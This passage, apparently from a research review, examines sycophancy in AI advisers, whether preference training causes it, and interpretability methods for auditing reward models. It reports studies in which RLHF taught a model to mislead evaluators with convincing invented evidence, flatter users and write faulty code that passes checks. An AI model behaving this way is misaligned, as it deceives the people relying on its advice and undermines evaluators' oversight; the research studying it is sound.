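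When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group had significantly higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people using the models (1.76 times as high), and chose the right course of action about as often.

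Part of the loss came from users' first messages, which left out information the model needed in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. More was lost when users gave their final answers. A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but users often left it out.

These results describe the whole assistant in use, so they don't show how far human preferences were responsible for them. Bean and colleagues did not compare versions of a model with and without preference training, and people may leave out symptoms however the model was trained. The study is still strong evidence that good answers to exam-style questions don't guarantee good advice.

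### Whether preference training is to blame

Researchers have to compare the same model before and after preference training to isolate the training's effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards. They first taught it by imitation to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Then they applied RLHF, using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers.

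The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering. These evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after RLHF, although the answers were hardly any more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, they accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before and 70.2% after. Before RLHF, the model's case for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

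With a second reward model, trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, acceptance of wrong answers rose similarly, from 41.0% to 65.1%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem came from flaws in the learned reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The study provides the clearest causal evidence of those discussed here, but it tested a single small model on questions about a text, and the evaluators had no decision of their own to make.

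Whether annotators reward flattery depends on who they are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three public preference datasets. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries.

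Some of this agreement is appropriate, since users are often right. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in favor of the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8), while in Anthropic's data it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5). The developer of an adviser could therefore make sycophancy more or less likely just by choosing a dataset, and users would have no way of knowing which one the developer chose.

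Measurements taken during training further complicate this account. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three families of models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives average scores on a test of advice questions, disputes and statements with doubtful assumptions. Higher scores mean more sycophantic answers.

| Model | After pretraining | After training by imitation | After preference training |
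|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the increase came from imitation. Across this test and two others, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose more in the stage after preference training, which used automatically checkable rewards, going from 81.8% to 93.5%.

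Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choices of training data are more responsible than human preferences. Their evidence is good for the three models they studied, but all three learned from preferences through direct preference optimisation or a close variant. None used a separate reward model at that stage, let alone one trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from millions of users. Imitation data can also reflect older preferences. If an earlier preference-trained model wrote some of the example answers, the habits it was rewarded for will show up at the imitation stage, as when OpenAI found mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5.

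Results also depend on what counts as giving way. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its initial confidence. In log-odds, the answer flips to the user's suggestion only when:

push from the claim ≥ initial lead of the model's own answer

Suppose a user's claim shifts two models 2 units toward a different answer. If one model initially favored its original answer by 1 unit and the other by 3, only the first changes its answer. Training often makes models more confident, so counting changed answers can make a model look less sycophantic after training even if pressure shifts it as much as before.

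After adjusting for the models' confidence, the researchers found two different behaviours in 13 copies of models from five families. Before any fine-tuning, every model favoured a claim made in the question, more strongly if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when the user simply objected after the model had answered, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every fine-tuned model changed its answer more often than its pretrained version did, even at equal confidence. Yang and colleagues had found that pretrained models changed correct answers more often than fine-tuned ones. Their test used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, with justifications and citations, and didn't adjust for confidence, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

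Sycophancy can also arise without annotators comparing responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a language model as judge, using rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The resulting model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played those values down. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

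Flattery in current models can have several causes, so the familiar explanation that advisers flatter because annotators like it is too simple. Each cause needs a different fix. An adviser that praises a reckless investment may have learned to do so from comparisons, imitation data or a rubric, or it may be reacting to what it remembers about the user.

### High-stakes advice, and the case for testing outcomes instead

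A mention of goblins in a mortgage answer is easy to spot, but a false statement about early-repayment charges is much harder to spot when it is written as confidently as a true one. Sycophancy is also hard to spot. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest. Wen and colleagues ran a programming test with a reward that imitated how people check code, and found that RLHF produced faulty programs that could pass every check the evaluators wrote. In both cases, bad answers could pass the checks people naturally apply, such as whether an answer sounds balanced or whether a program runs.

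People who need advice also have trouble checking it. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad. Two users sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither could have known that someone else had received the opposite advice.

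The annotators may have been no better equipped. Wen and colleagues note that human feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each judgement. Their own evaluators were paid for accuracy and had the source text, yet they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers in the comparison even before the model was trained with RLHF. A lay annotator judging two answers about a headache has no source text to check. If that annotator and the eventual patient are likely to miss the same error, more feedback from patients won't correct it.

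The main reason for wanting traceability in high-stakes advice is that the same bad answer can have different causes, which need different fixes. Suppose a clinic discovers that its adviser is too reassuring about headaches. If lay annotators taught it to be reassuring, its answers about chest pain are suspect too, and the developer needs new judgements from clinicians. If users are instead leaving out symptoms, the adviser needs to ask better questions.

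To someone responsible for patients, whether advice works may matter much more than where it came from. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with human users before any public deployment in healthcare. Such testing has advantages over tracing. It doesn't require access to the developer's logs or training data, and it covers the whole system, including the effect of information that users leave out. It can also give a usable result where a trace would be ambiguous, since many different rewards can fit the same comparisons. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because of the model's behavior, without having established the cause.

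That reply is right about deciding whether to release an adviser. Bean and colleagues could not have learned from a complete record of every annotator and comparison that users did no better than people with a search engine. But a test only helps if it measures the right outcome, and OpenAI's trial had measured whether users were pleased. Cheaper substitutes for human testing also didn't work in the medical study. Scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, and results from simulated patients predicted this only weakly.

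Tests with people are slow, and models change quickly. GPT-4o alone had five major updates in its first year, and by the time the medical study appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-5.1. Tests can also miss rare failures. If an adviser gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 conversations, a test with 600 conversations has a 55% chance of missing it (0.999^600 ≈ 0.55). Much financial and legal advice also has no clear outcome to test. Whether someone should have kept £20,000 in reserve may not be apparent for years, and depends partly on how much they value security.

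Developers also can't tell from a test result what to change. OpenAI had counted its models' mentions of goblins in November 2025, but it found the reward that caused them only after GPT-5.5 had started training, too late to keep the habit out of that model.

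## Looking inside trained reward models

A developer who inspects a reward model before training a policy against it may catch an unwanted preference before it reaches the adviser. The developer can trace how the model computes a score, or have it score a very large number of answers and study which ones score highly. Researchers have found odd preferences with both methods, including some that did not come from the comparisons used to train the reward model. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small, openly available models.

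### Splitting a score between layers

Most reward models end in the weighted sum described earlier, r = w · h + b, where h is the final hidden state. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which introduces a software library of the same name, uses this sum to divide a score among the parts of the model that produced it.

At each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers. The list starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it twice. First an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes the result. Since the components only add to the list, the final hidden state is a plain sum:

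h = start + attention₁ + MLP₁ + … + attention_L + MLP_L

Taking the weighted sum of each part separately gives every component its own share of the score:

r = w · start + w · attention₁ + w · MLP₁ + … + w · attention_L + w · MLP_L + b

Suppose a reward model with one layer and b = 0 gives the cautious mortgage answer 1.3 and the confident one 0.2. The split might look like this:

| Component | Cautious answer | Confident answer | Gap |
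|---|---|---|---|
| Starting encoding | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MLP | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Score | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The algebra is exact, but it omits the step just before the weighted sum, where real models rescale h to a standard size. The amount of rescaling depends on all the components together. Nadaf treats this step as part of w, which makes the shares slightly inexact.

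Nadaf applied the method to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. ArmoRM combines 19 separate scores in proportions that vary with the prompt, so the library uses an average direction in place of w for that model. Nadaf used 200 preference pairs for each of three qualities: helpfulness, safety and correctness. For each quality in both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of the 200 pairs. In Skywork, the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. These results might suggest that the models form their preferences near the end.

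### Testing for cause by swapping activations

A component's share includes only what it adds to the score directly. Suppose an early layer detects that an answer recommends a cash reserve and encodes this in a direction orthogonal to w. A later layer uses that information to raise the score by 0.9. The early layer's share is zero and the later layer's is 0.9, even though the later layer's contribution depended on the early layer's output.

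Activation patching tests for this kind of dependence. The researcher runs the model on both answers and saves the output of every component. They then run it again on the preferred answer, but replace one component's output with the saved output from the rejected answer:

patch effect = original score − score after the swap

In the cash-reserve example, swapping either layer lowers the score by 0.9, so patching reveals the early layer's role. However, Nadaf reports that patching all 64 attention and MLP components takes about 30 minutes, while computing the shares takes about 10 seconds per pair.

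Nadaf ranked the 64 components by the size of their share and again by the size of their patch effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

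The helpfulness pair in Skywork had the sharpest contrast between how much an MLP contributed to the gap and how much swapping it changed the score. The last MLP contributed 5.60 points to the gap, and the two before it contributed 1.90 and 0.91, but swapping these late MLPs barely changed the score. Swapping the first layer's MLP changed it by 30.31 points, and swapping the second layer's changed it by 11.53.

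Nadaf attributes the result to redundancy, meaning that other paths through the model compensate when a late component changes. That can't be right for the last MLP, because no later layer could compensate for it. How the library handles answers of different lengths may explain the result better. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer was longer, the swap never reached its final token, where the model computes the score. A swap in the last MLP would then have no effect, whatever that MLP contributed.

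The large early effects are also hard to interpret. Across the helpfulness pairs, the two answers' scores differed by an average of 6.4 points, so a change of 30 points is far larger than the model's preference for one answer over the other. The first layer works on individual words, and the two answers have different words in the same positions, so swapping its output may mostly scramble the text.

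The experiment is also very small. Nadaf, the paper's only author, patched one pair for each quality in each model and describes the individual figures as point estimates. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about where Skywork or ArmoRM forms its preferences. The general warning still holds, because the cash-reserve example shows that a share and a causal effect can differ even in a very simple model.

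The paper's tests for bias need the same caution, because they use only one to three pairs of answers per bias and Nadaf recommends at least 30. Each pair compares a neutral answer with a version that is, for example, longer or more flattering. Skywork scored confident answers lower and ArmoRM scored them higher, but each result comes from only two pairs.

Another test added a direction for a concept, such as agreement with the user, to Skywork's internal state. The score rose linearly with the amount added. Nadaf takes this as strong evidence that the model represents the concept in this way, but the library adds the direction at the final layer by default, and a weighted sum responds linearly to anything added there. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with w, as the algebra predicts, so the test adds little to the alignment figures.

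A more general weakness of patching is that it can misjudge components that work together. Suppose two layers each detect cautious advice, and the score rises if either does. Swapping one layer changes nothing because the other still works, so both look irrelevant. If the score rises only when both detect it, swapping either one removes the whole increase, and adding up the two effects counts it twice. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a standard patching estimate always includes such interactions. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found components whose importance was hidden or exaggerated for this reason. Results also depend on how the researcher chooses the pair and measures the change. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) makes this point, drawing on earlier methodological work, and treats a patching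 result as causal evidence under one particular setup.

### Working out what a component responds to

Even a reliable patch effect shows only that a component affects the reward model's score. An auditor also needs to know what the component responds to, such as the length of a response or the quality of its advice.

A simple approach is to look for neurons, the individual numbers inside the network, that rise and fall with a known feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) did this for length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. They selected the neurons that tracked each feature most closely across 500 examples and fixed them at their median values whenever the model scored an answer. This changed less than 2% of the neurons in each of two reward models, mostly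 in the early layers.

In one example, a reward model called FsfairX scored a well-formatted but false explanation of autumn leaves higher than a plain, correct one, at −3.031 against −3.047. After the edit, the correct answer scored higher, at −3.063 against −3.125. Both gaps are tiny. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the false answer's chance of being preferred fell from 50.4% to 48.4%.

The effect on benchmarks was also small. When the better answer was the shorter one, FsfairX chose it 77.9% of the time before the edit and 78.0% after. Simply subtracting a penalty for every character raised this to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the better answer was longer. So length probably doesn't affect FsfairX's scores mainly through the neurons that track it. Yet language models trained on the edited reward models' choices usually did somewhat better than those trained on the originals'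 choices, so the edit may have had benefits that don't show up in the accuracy figures.

A component can also track several things at once, which makes it easy to mislabel. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines attention heads, the units that make up an attention component, in language models rather than reward models. It ranks the heads by their apparent link to social bias, then ranks them again using response length alone. In one model the two rankings had a correlation of −0.95, so observing the heads could not establish whether they reflected bias or length. Disabling the supposed bias heads did not reduce unfair answers any more than disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

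Sparse autoencoders avoid having to choose the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal state from a few active features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature i has a strength f_i and a direction d_i:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Applying the reward model's weights gives each feature's approximate share of the score, f_i × (w · d_i). If people can work out what the features stand for, they can read the score as a list of reasons. Nadaf's library supports this calculation, but Nadaf lists it as a future experiment.

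An informal 2024 study trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six layers of an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers took the 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's public data on which the model's scores differed most. They used a fast approximation to pick 300 of the 32,000 features in a layer, then removed these one at a time and measured the change in score. One feature was active on the word "know" in "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02, so the model had been penalising an admission of ignorance. Other features lowered the score for web addresses, or raised it for thanks and for telling users they were right.

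The researchers then checked these interpretations by editing answers. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, even though nobody had thanked the model. So did adding a statement that the user was right and the model wrong. Removing the matching features usually reversed only part of the increase. For a few features, such as one active on film titles, the researchers couldn't write an edit that changed the score as they expected.

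The preference against web addresses plausibly comes from the training data. In Anthropic's training comparisons, the opening characters of a web address appeared only in the rejected answer 940 times and only in the preferred answer 199 times. An adviser trained with this reward model might learn not to link to official guidance on tax or benefits, even when a link would help.

A person could find such quirks without an autoencoder by reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they have in common and editing other answers to test the guess. The edits are the most convincing part of the 2024 study, and they would work just as well with this simpler method. Features can suggest ideas that a reader would miss, and can reveal when an edit changed something by accident, such as the final full stop. The researchers didn't test whether features found more than careful reading would have.

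In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) searched for features more systematically. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then looked for features that were much more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. On a sample of 500 features, its ratings exactly matched human annotators' ratings more than 80% of the time. The team kept 32 features and used them to find the comparisons that were most informative about safety. Reversing the labels on a small share of these and retraining made the reward model much worse at judging safety, but hardly affected its judgement of ordinary conversation.

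That test supports the 32 features as a group, but individual labels can still be misleading. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. But under the paper's formula, the feature's positive score means it was more active in the chosen answers, which were mostly the safer ones. Perhaps the feature responds to refusals that mention the harm, in which case the label gives the right topic but misrepresents what the reward model favours.

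### Ranking every one-word answer

Scores alone can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible single-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Because the ranking includes every token, it doesn't depend on which answers the researchers chose to test. The scores are also comparable because all the answers respond to the same prompt.

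The models scored answers very differently. One developer had released two models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model's top answers included "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama model ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" highly. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence. The Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" was also among the very lowest.

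Christian and colleagues compared the models with human choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. On average, two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, but a reward model and the human ranking agreed only about 65% of the time. "Black people" ranked around 200th in the human ranking and around 6,600th on average in the models' rankings.

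The researchers suspect that training on harmlessness caused this. Terms for minority groups often appear in offensive answers, which annotators reject, so a reward model may learn to give low scores to the terms themselves. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check it against the training data. The website's users also aren't a representative sample, and they had pictures and background information that the models lacked.

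When the researchers also asked for the worst thing ever, the first ranking was not simply reversed. Some answers, including "depends", scored well on both questions. Many models also gave higher scores to common words, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were. Training on annotators' choices between two full answers would not obviously teach a model to prefer common words, so the researchers suspect that this pattern came from the underlying language model.

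The main limitation is that people don't ask advisers for one-word answers. The researchers used an optimisation method to search for longer high-scoring answers and found similar themes, but many of the results were ungrammatical strings that no adviser would write. A low score for "homosexuals" as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever doesn't show how the model would score a full answer to a gay couple asking about inheritance, but it does give an auditor a good reason to test such answers.

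### Preferences inherited from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" depended on which language model a developer had started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten reward models again with 54 versions of the question. They used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships, such as love and family). When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

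The underlying language models had the same leaning before anyone turned them into reward models. The researchers measured this with the implicit reward described earlier, which normally compares a model before and after training. Here they compared two unrelated models, by how much likelier Llama makes each word than Gemma does:

score = ½ (p_Gemma + p_Llama) × log(p_Llama / p_Gemma)

The first factor excludes words that neither model would produce, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can still be huge. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

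These comparisons alone don't rule out different preference data as the cause. So the researchers trained their own reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed. When the researchers varied the amount of data, more comparisons made the final gap smaller, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

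Even that many comparisons didn't always close the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap remained after 100,000 comparisons. Two existing reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though their developers had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

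The experiment covers only small models, single words and a few base models. Its title slightly overstates the role of pretraining. The researchers started from versions of Llama and Gemma already tuned for conversation, so earlier preference training may have contributed to the leaning they found. But the untuned versions had the same leaning, so at least part of it probably comes from pretraining.

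The two reward models learned from identical comparisons, which is the most important detail for tracing. Even a perfect record of those comparisons, including every annotator, instruction and reason, couldn't explain why one model prefers "freedom" and the other "love", because the record would be the same for both. Training changes a model only where its predictions miss the labels. If few comparisons bear on whether independence matters more than family, the reward model's preference between them comes largely from the starting model.

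Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differ when only the random seed of pretraining changes. The differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma are more systematic, since they recur across sizes and versions. Suppose someone asks an AI adviser whether to take a better job far from an ailing parent, and it favours the job. That preference could come from the annotators or from the base model's pretraining text. To tell which, an auditor would need to know which base model the developer used and, ideally, to train a second reward model from a different base on the same comparisons.

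### Who can look

Splitting a score, swapping activations and training a sparse autoencoder all require the reward model's weights. Nadaf notes that these methods therefore can't be applied to the closed reward models that leading developers use in training. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major industry or nonprofit laboratory had openly released a reward model. Open releases have since become more common, but most are models built for research, and developers seldom release the ones they use to train their products. The advisers that most people use may therefore lack the preferences that researchers have found in Skywork or FsfairX, and may have others that no outsider has looked for.

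Outsiders can rank one-word answers if they can submit them and see their scores, so a developer could allow this without sharing the weights. With the same access, outsiders could also repeat the edits from the 2024 study and check whether adding flattery or removing a warning raises an answer's score.

Researchers can also look for traces of the reward in the finished adviser. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* describes probes, small models trained to use a tuned language model's internal state to estimate the feedback an answer would have received. The researchers then compared these estimates with the true feedback. This method doesn't need the reward model's weights, but it does need the adviser's weights and a sample of the original feedback, which the developers of the leading commercial advisers don't publish either.

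## Reward models designed to explain their scores

A developer can build a reward model whose score is made of parts that people can read, rather than trying to explain the scores of a finished model. The developer could then publish the parts of each score without releasing the model's weights. In several of these designs, the parts determine the score exactly. The difficulty is establishing that a part called "safety" responds to safety, and most of the designers tested the accuracy of the final score much more thoroughly than whether the parts matched their names.

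### Named sub-scores

ArmoRM, one of the two models in Nadaf's experiments, gives each answer 19 named sub-scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and added 19 linear heads, each of which uses the final hidden state to predict one rating, such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity or safety. They trained the heads on eight datasets in which people or language models had rated single answers. Ratings keep information that comparisons lose, because a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 produces the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

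A small network called the gate then sets how much each sub-score counts. Its only input is the prompt, and its weights add up to one. Since most of the sub-scores rise with length, Wang and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the verbosity sub-score from each. They choose the multiple λ so that the adjusted sub-score no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset:

score = sum over i of gateᵢ(prompt) × (rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity)

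The gate might give the most weight to safety for a question about a rash, and to correctness for a tax calculation. Wang and colleagues give the example of a score that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. An auditor who saw that split could identify the bias and set the weight on length to zero. However, the weights change with the prompt, so the auditor has to read them again each time. This is why Nadaf warns against treating any single direction as ArmoRM's preferences.

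ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, while the ordinary reward model it was built on scored 83.6. Scores rose most on difficult chat questions, from 65.1 to 76.8, and rose from 86.4 to 97.3 on reasoning questions, but fell slightly on ordinary chat, from 99.4 to 96.9. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because the heads and the gate also learned from additional data. On RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, ArmoRM scores 66.5, below several ordinary reward models of the same size.

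An auditor can use the names of the sub-scores to trace a score part of the way back to people. Five of the sub-scores come from HelpSteer, a dataset rated by 200 annotators in the United States, and five come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Both datasets include a helpfulness rating, but Wang and colleagues kept the two separate because different judges had followed different rubrics. An auditor can therefore see whose idea of helpfulness raised a score. The gate is much harder to trace because it learned from ten sets of pairwise comparisons. If it puts a heavy weight on safety, that weight needs as much explaining as any other learned preference.

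### An audit of ArmoRM's names

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM's final score but not its individual heads. An informal independent audit later tested the heads by counting how often each gave a higher sub-score to the answer that annotators had preferred. It reported that only 1 of the 19 heads predicted human judgement above chance on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. On more structured data, it reported that 17 heads did so on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer in which people rated each answer on five qualities.

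The audit also built HelpSteer2 pairs for those five qualities, in which the two answers differed clearly on one quality and only slightly on the others. The table shows how often each head chose the preferred or higher-rated answer.

| Head | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, all qualities varying | HelpSteer2, mainly this quality varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
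| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The counts of passing heads exaggerate the contrast. To pass on HH-RLHF, a head had to choose correctly at least 65% of the time, which is much stricter than beating chance. Three more heads scored 56.8%, 59.9% and 61.3%, which luck alone would almost never produce with 800 pairs. On HelpSteer2, four of the five heads in the middle column also fall below 65%, yet the audit counts 18 of 19 as passing. The heads did do better on the structured data, but the counts of 1 and 18 seem to be based on different standards.

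Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the test data. When two answers differed mainly in verbosity, the verbosity head identified the wordier one 95% of the time. Its 39% on HH-RLHF therefore suggests that annotators there usually chose the shorter answer, so even a perfect measure of verbosity would have scored below 50%. The helpfulness result may have a similar explanation, because some HH-RLHF annotators were choosing the less harmful answer and should have rejected helpful replies to dangerous requests. The audit used the first 800 rows instead of a random sample, so the proportion of such pairs could be high.

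The heads are also part of the problem, because they don't separate the qualities they are named after. Across 1,600 answers, the helpfulness and correctness sub-scores had a rank correlation of 0.94. On the 200 pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the helpfulness head picked the better answer 67% of the time, while four other heads did so 71% or 72% of the time. With so few pairs, those gaps could be due to chance, but the helpfulness head clearly had no advantage at judging helpfulness. Some correlation is legitimate, because correct answers tend to be helpful. But all 19 heads read the same frozen hidden state, which an earlier stage of training had shaped to predict a single overall preference, and nothing in the heads' own training pushed their scores apart.

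The audit also seems to have mislabelled some of the model's outputs. It reports results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is among the 19 that Wang and colleagues list. Its "safety" head did well on pairs that test refusals, choosing correctly 87% to 95% of the time on the clearest ones, but many of the sub-scores rise and fall together, so a mislabelled head might have done as well. The five heads in the table are on the published list, and the results for verbosity and complexity fit their names. These five were also trained on HelpSteer, so the similar HelpSteer2 data was not an independent test.

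A developer who wanted a head for "appropriate financial caution" would need the same kind of targeted pairs, with two mortgage answers that differ in caution but match in length, politeness and sourcing. Ordinary comparisons can't validate such a head, for the same reason they can't separate length from sourcing.

### Scores made of sparse features

Named heads require ratings for every quality, which are expensive. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this cost with a model called SARM, which learns from ordinary comparisons. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states halfway through a Llama 3 model, using general web text. They then discard the later layers and attach the autoencoder's encoder at the halfway point, so that the score is a weighted sum of feature strengths:

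score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its learned weight. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, M is 65,536, but the encoder keeps only the 192 strongest features for each answer and sets the rest to zero. The features account for the whole score in SARM, whereas an autoencoder added to a finished reward model leaves some of the hidden state unexplained.

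Suppose an AI adviser answers a mortgage question by calculating the £900 of interest, warning the user never to email bank details, and suggesting that they hide another loan from the lender. The table uses three of SARM's published features with their real weights, but the feature strengths are invented.

| Feature, as named by GPT-4o | Weight | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | 1,000 | +0.801 |
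| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | 500 | +0.353 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | 200 | −0.175 |
| Score from these three | | | 0.979 |

If the developer deleted the suggestion about the loan and nothing else changed, the score would rise by 0.175. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the edited answer would have a 54% chance of being preferred to the original. In a real case, the deletion would also change other features, and about 190 more features would contribute to the total score.

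The sum is only as informative as the features' names. GPT-4o wrote the names after reading passages that activated each feature. It reported no clear exceptions for "ethical considerations", but one of the three published examples for that feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor might conclude that the reward model had rewarded the mortgage answer's ethics when it had rewarded a polite closing line. Many other features have no name because they were rarely or never active on the text that Zhang and colleagues used for naming.

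On RewardBench 2, SARM scored 73.6, and Skywork's standard reward model, which has nearly twice as many parameters, scored 71.8. Interpretability therefore did not obviously reduce overall accuracy, although SARM was slightly worse on factual questions (68.5 against 69.7) and on safety (91.3 against 94.2). When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. This shows that training the encoder helps, and the researchers take it as evidence that the model benefits from interpretable features. However, the version with the random encoder scored only about five points lower even though nobody could name its features, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right.

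Zhang and colleagues tested the features more directly by changing a weight. They found the feature most associated with preferred answers in one safety dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed for everything else. Part of this result is guaranteed, because a weight can only affect answers in which its feature is active. The test does show that the feature is active in much the same kind of answer in a new dataset, but not whether it responds to safe content or, for example, to the usual wording of a refusal.

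SparseRM's scores are harder to interpret, although Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the model as lightweight and interpretable. It takes 256 directions from an existing autoencoder, half from features more common in preferred answers and half from features more common in rejected ones. It measures how far an answer's hidden state points along each direction, then passes the 256 measurements through a small neural network with 512 hidden units. The network can combine them in complicated ways, so the score isn't a sum of named contributions.

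Liu and colleagues also tried other inputs to the same kind of network. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
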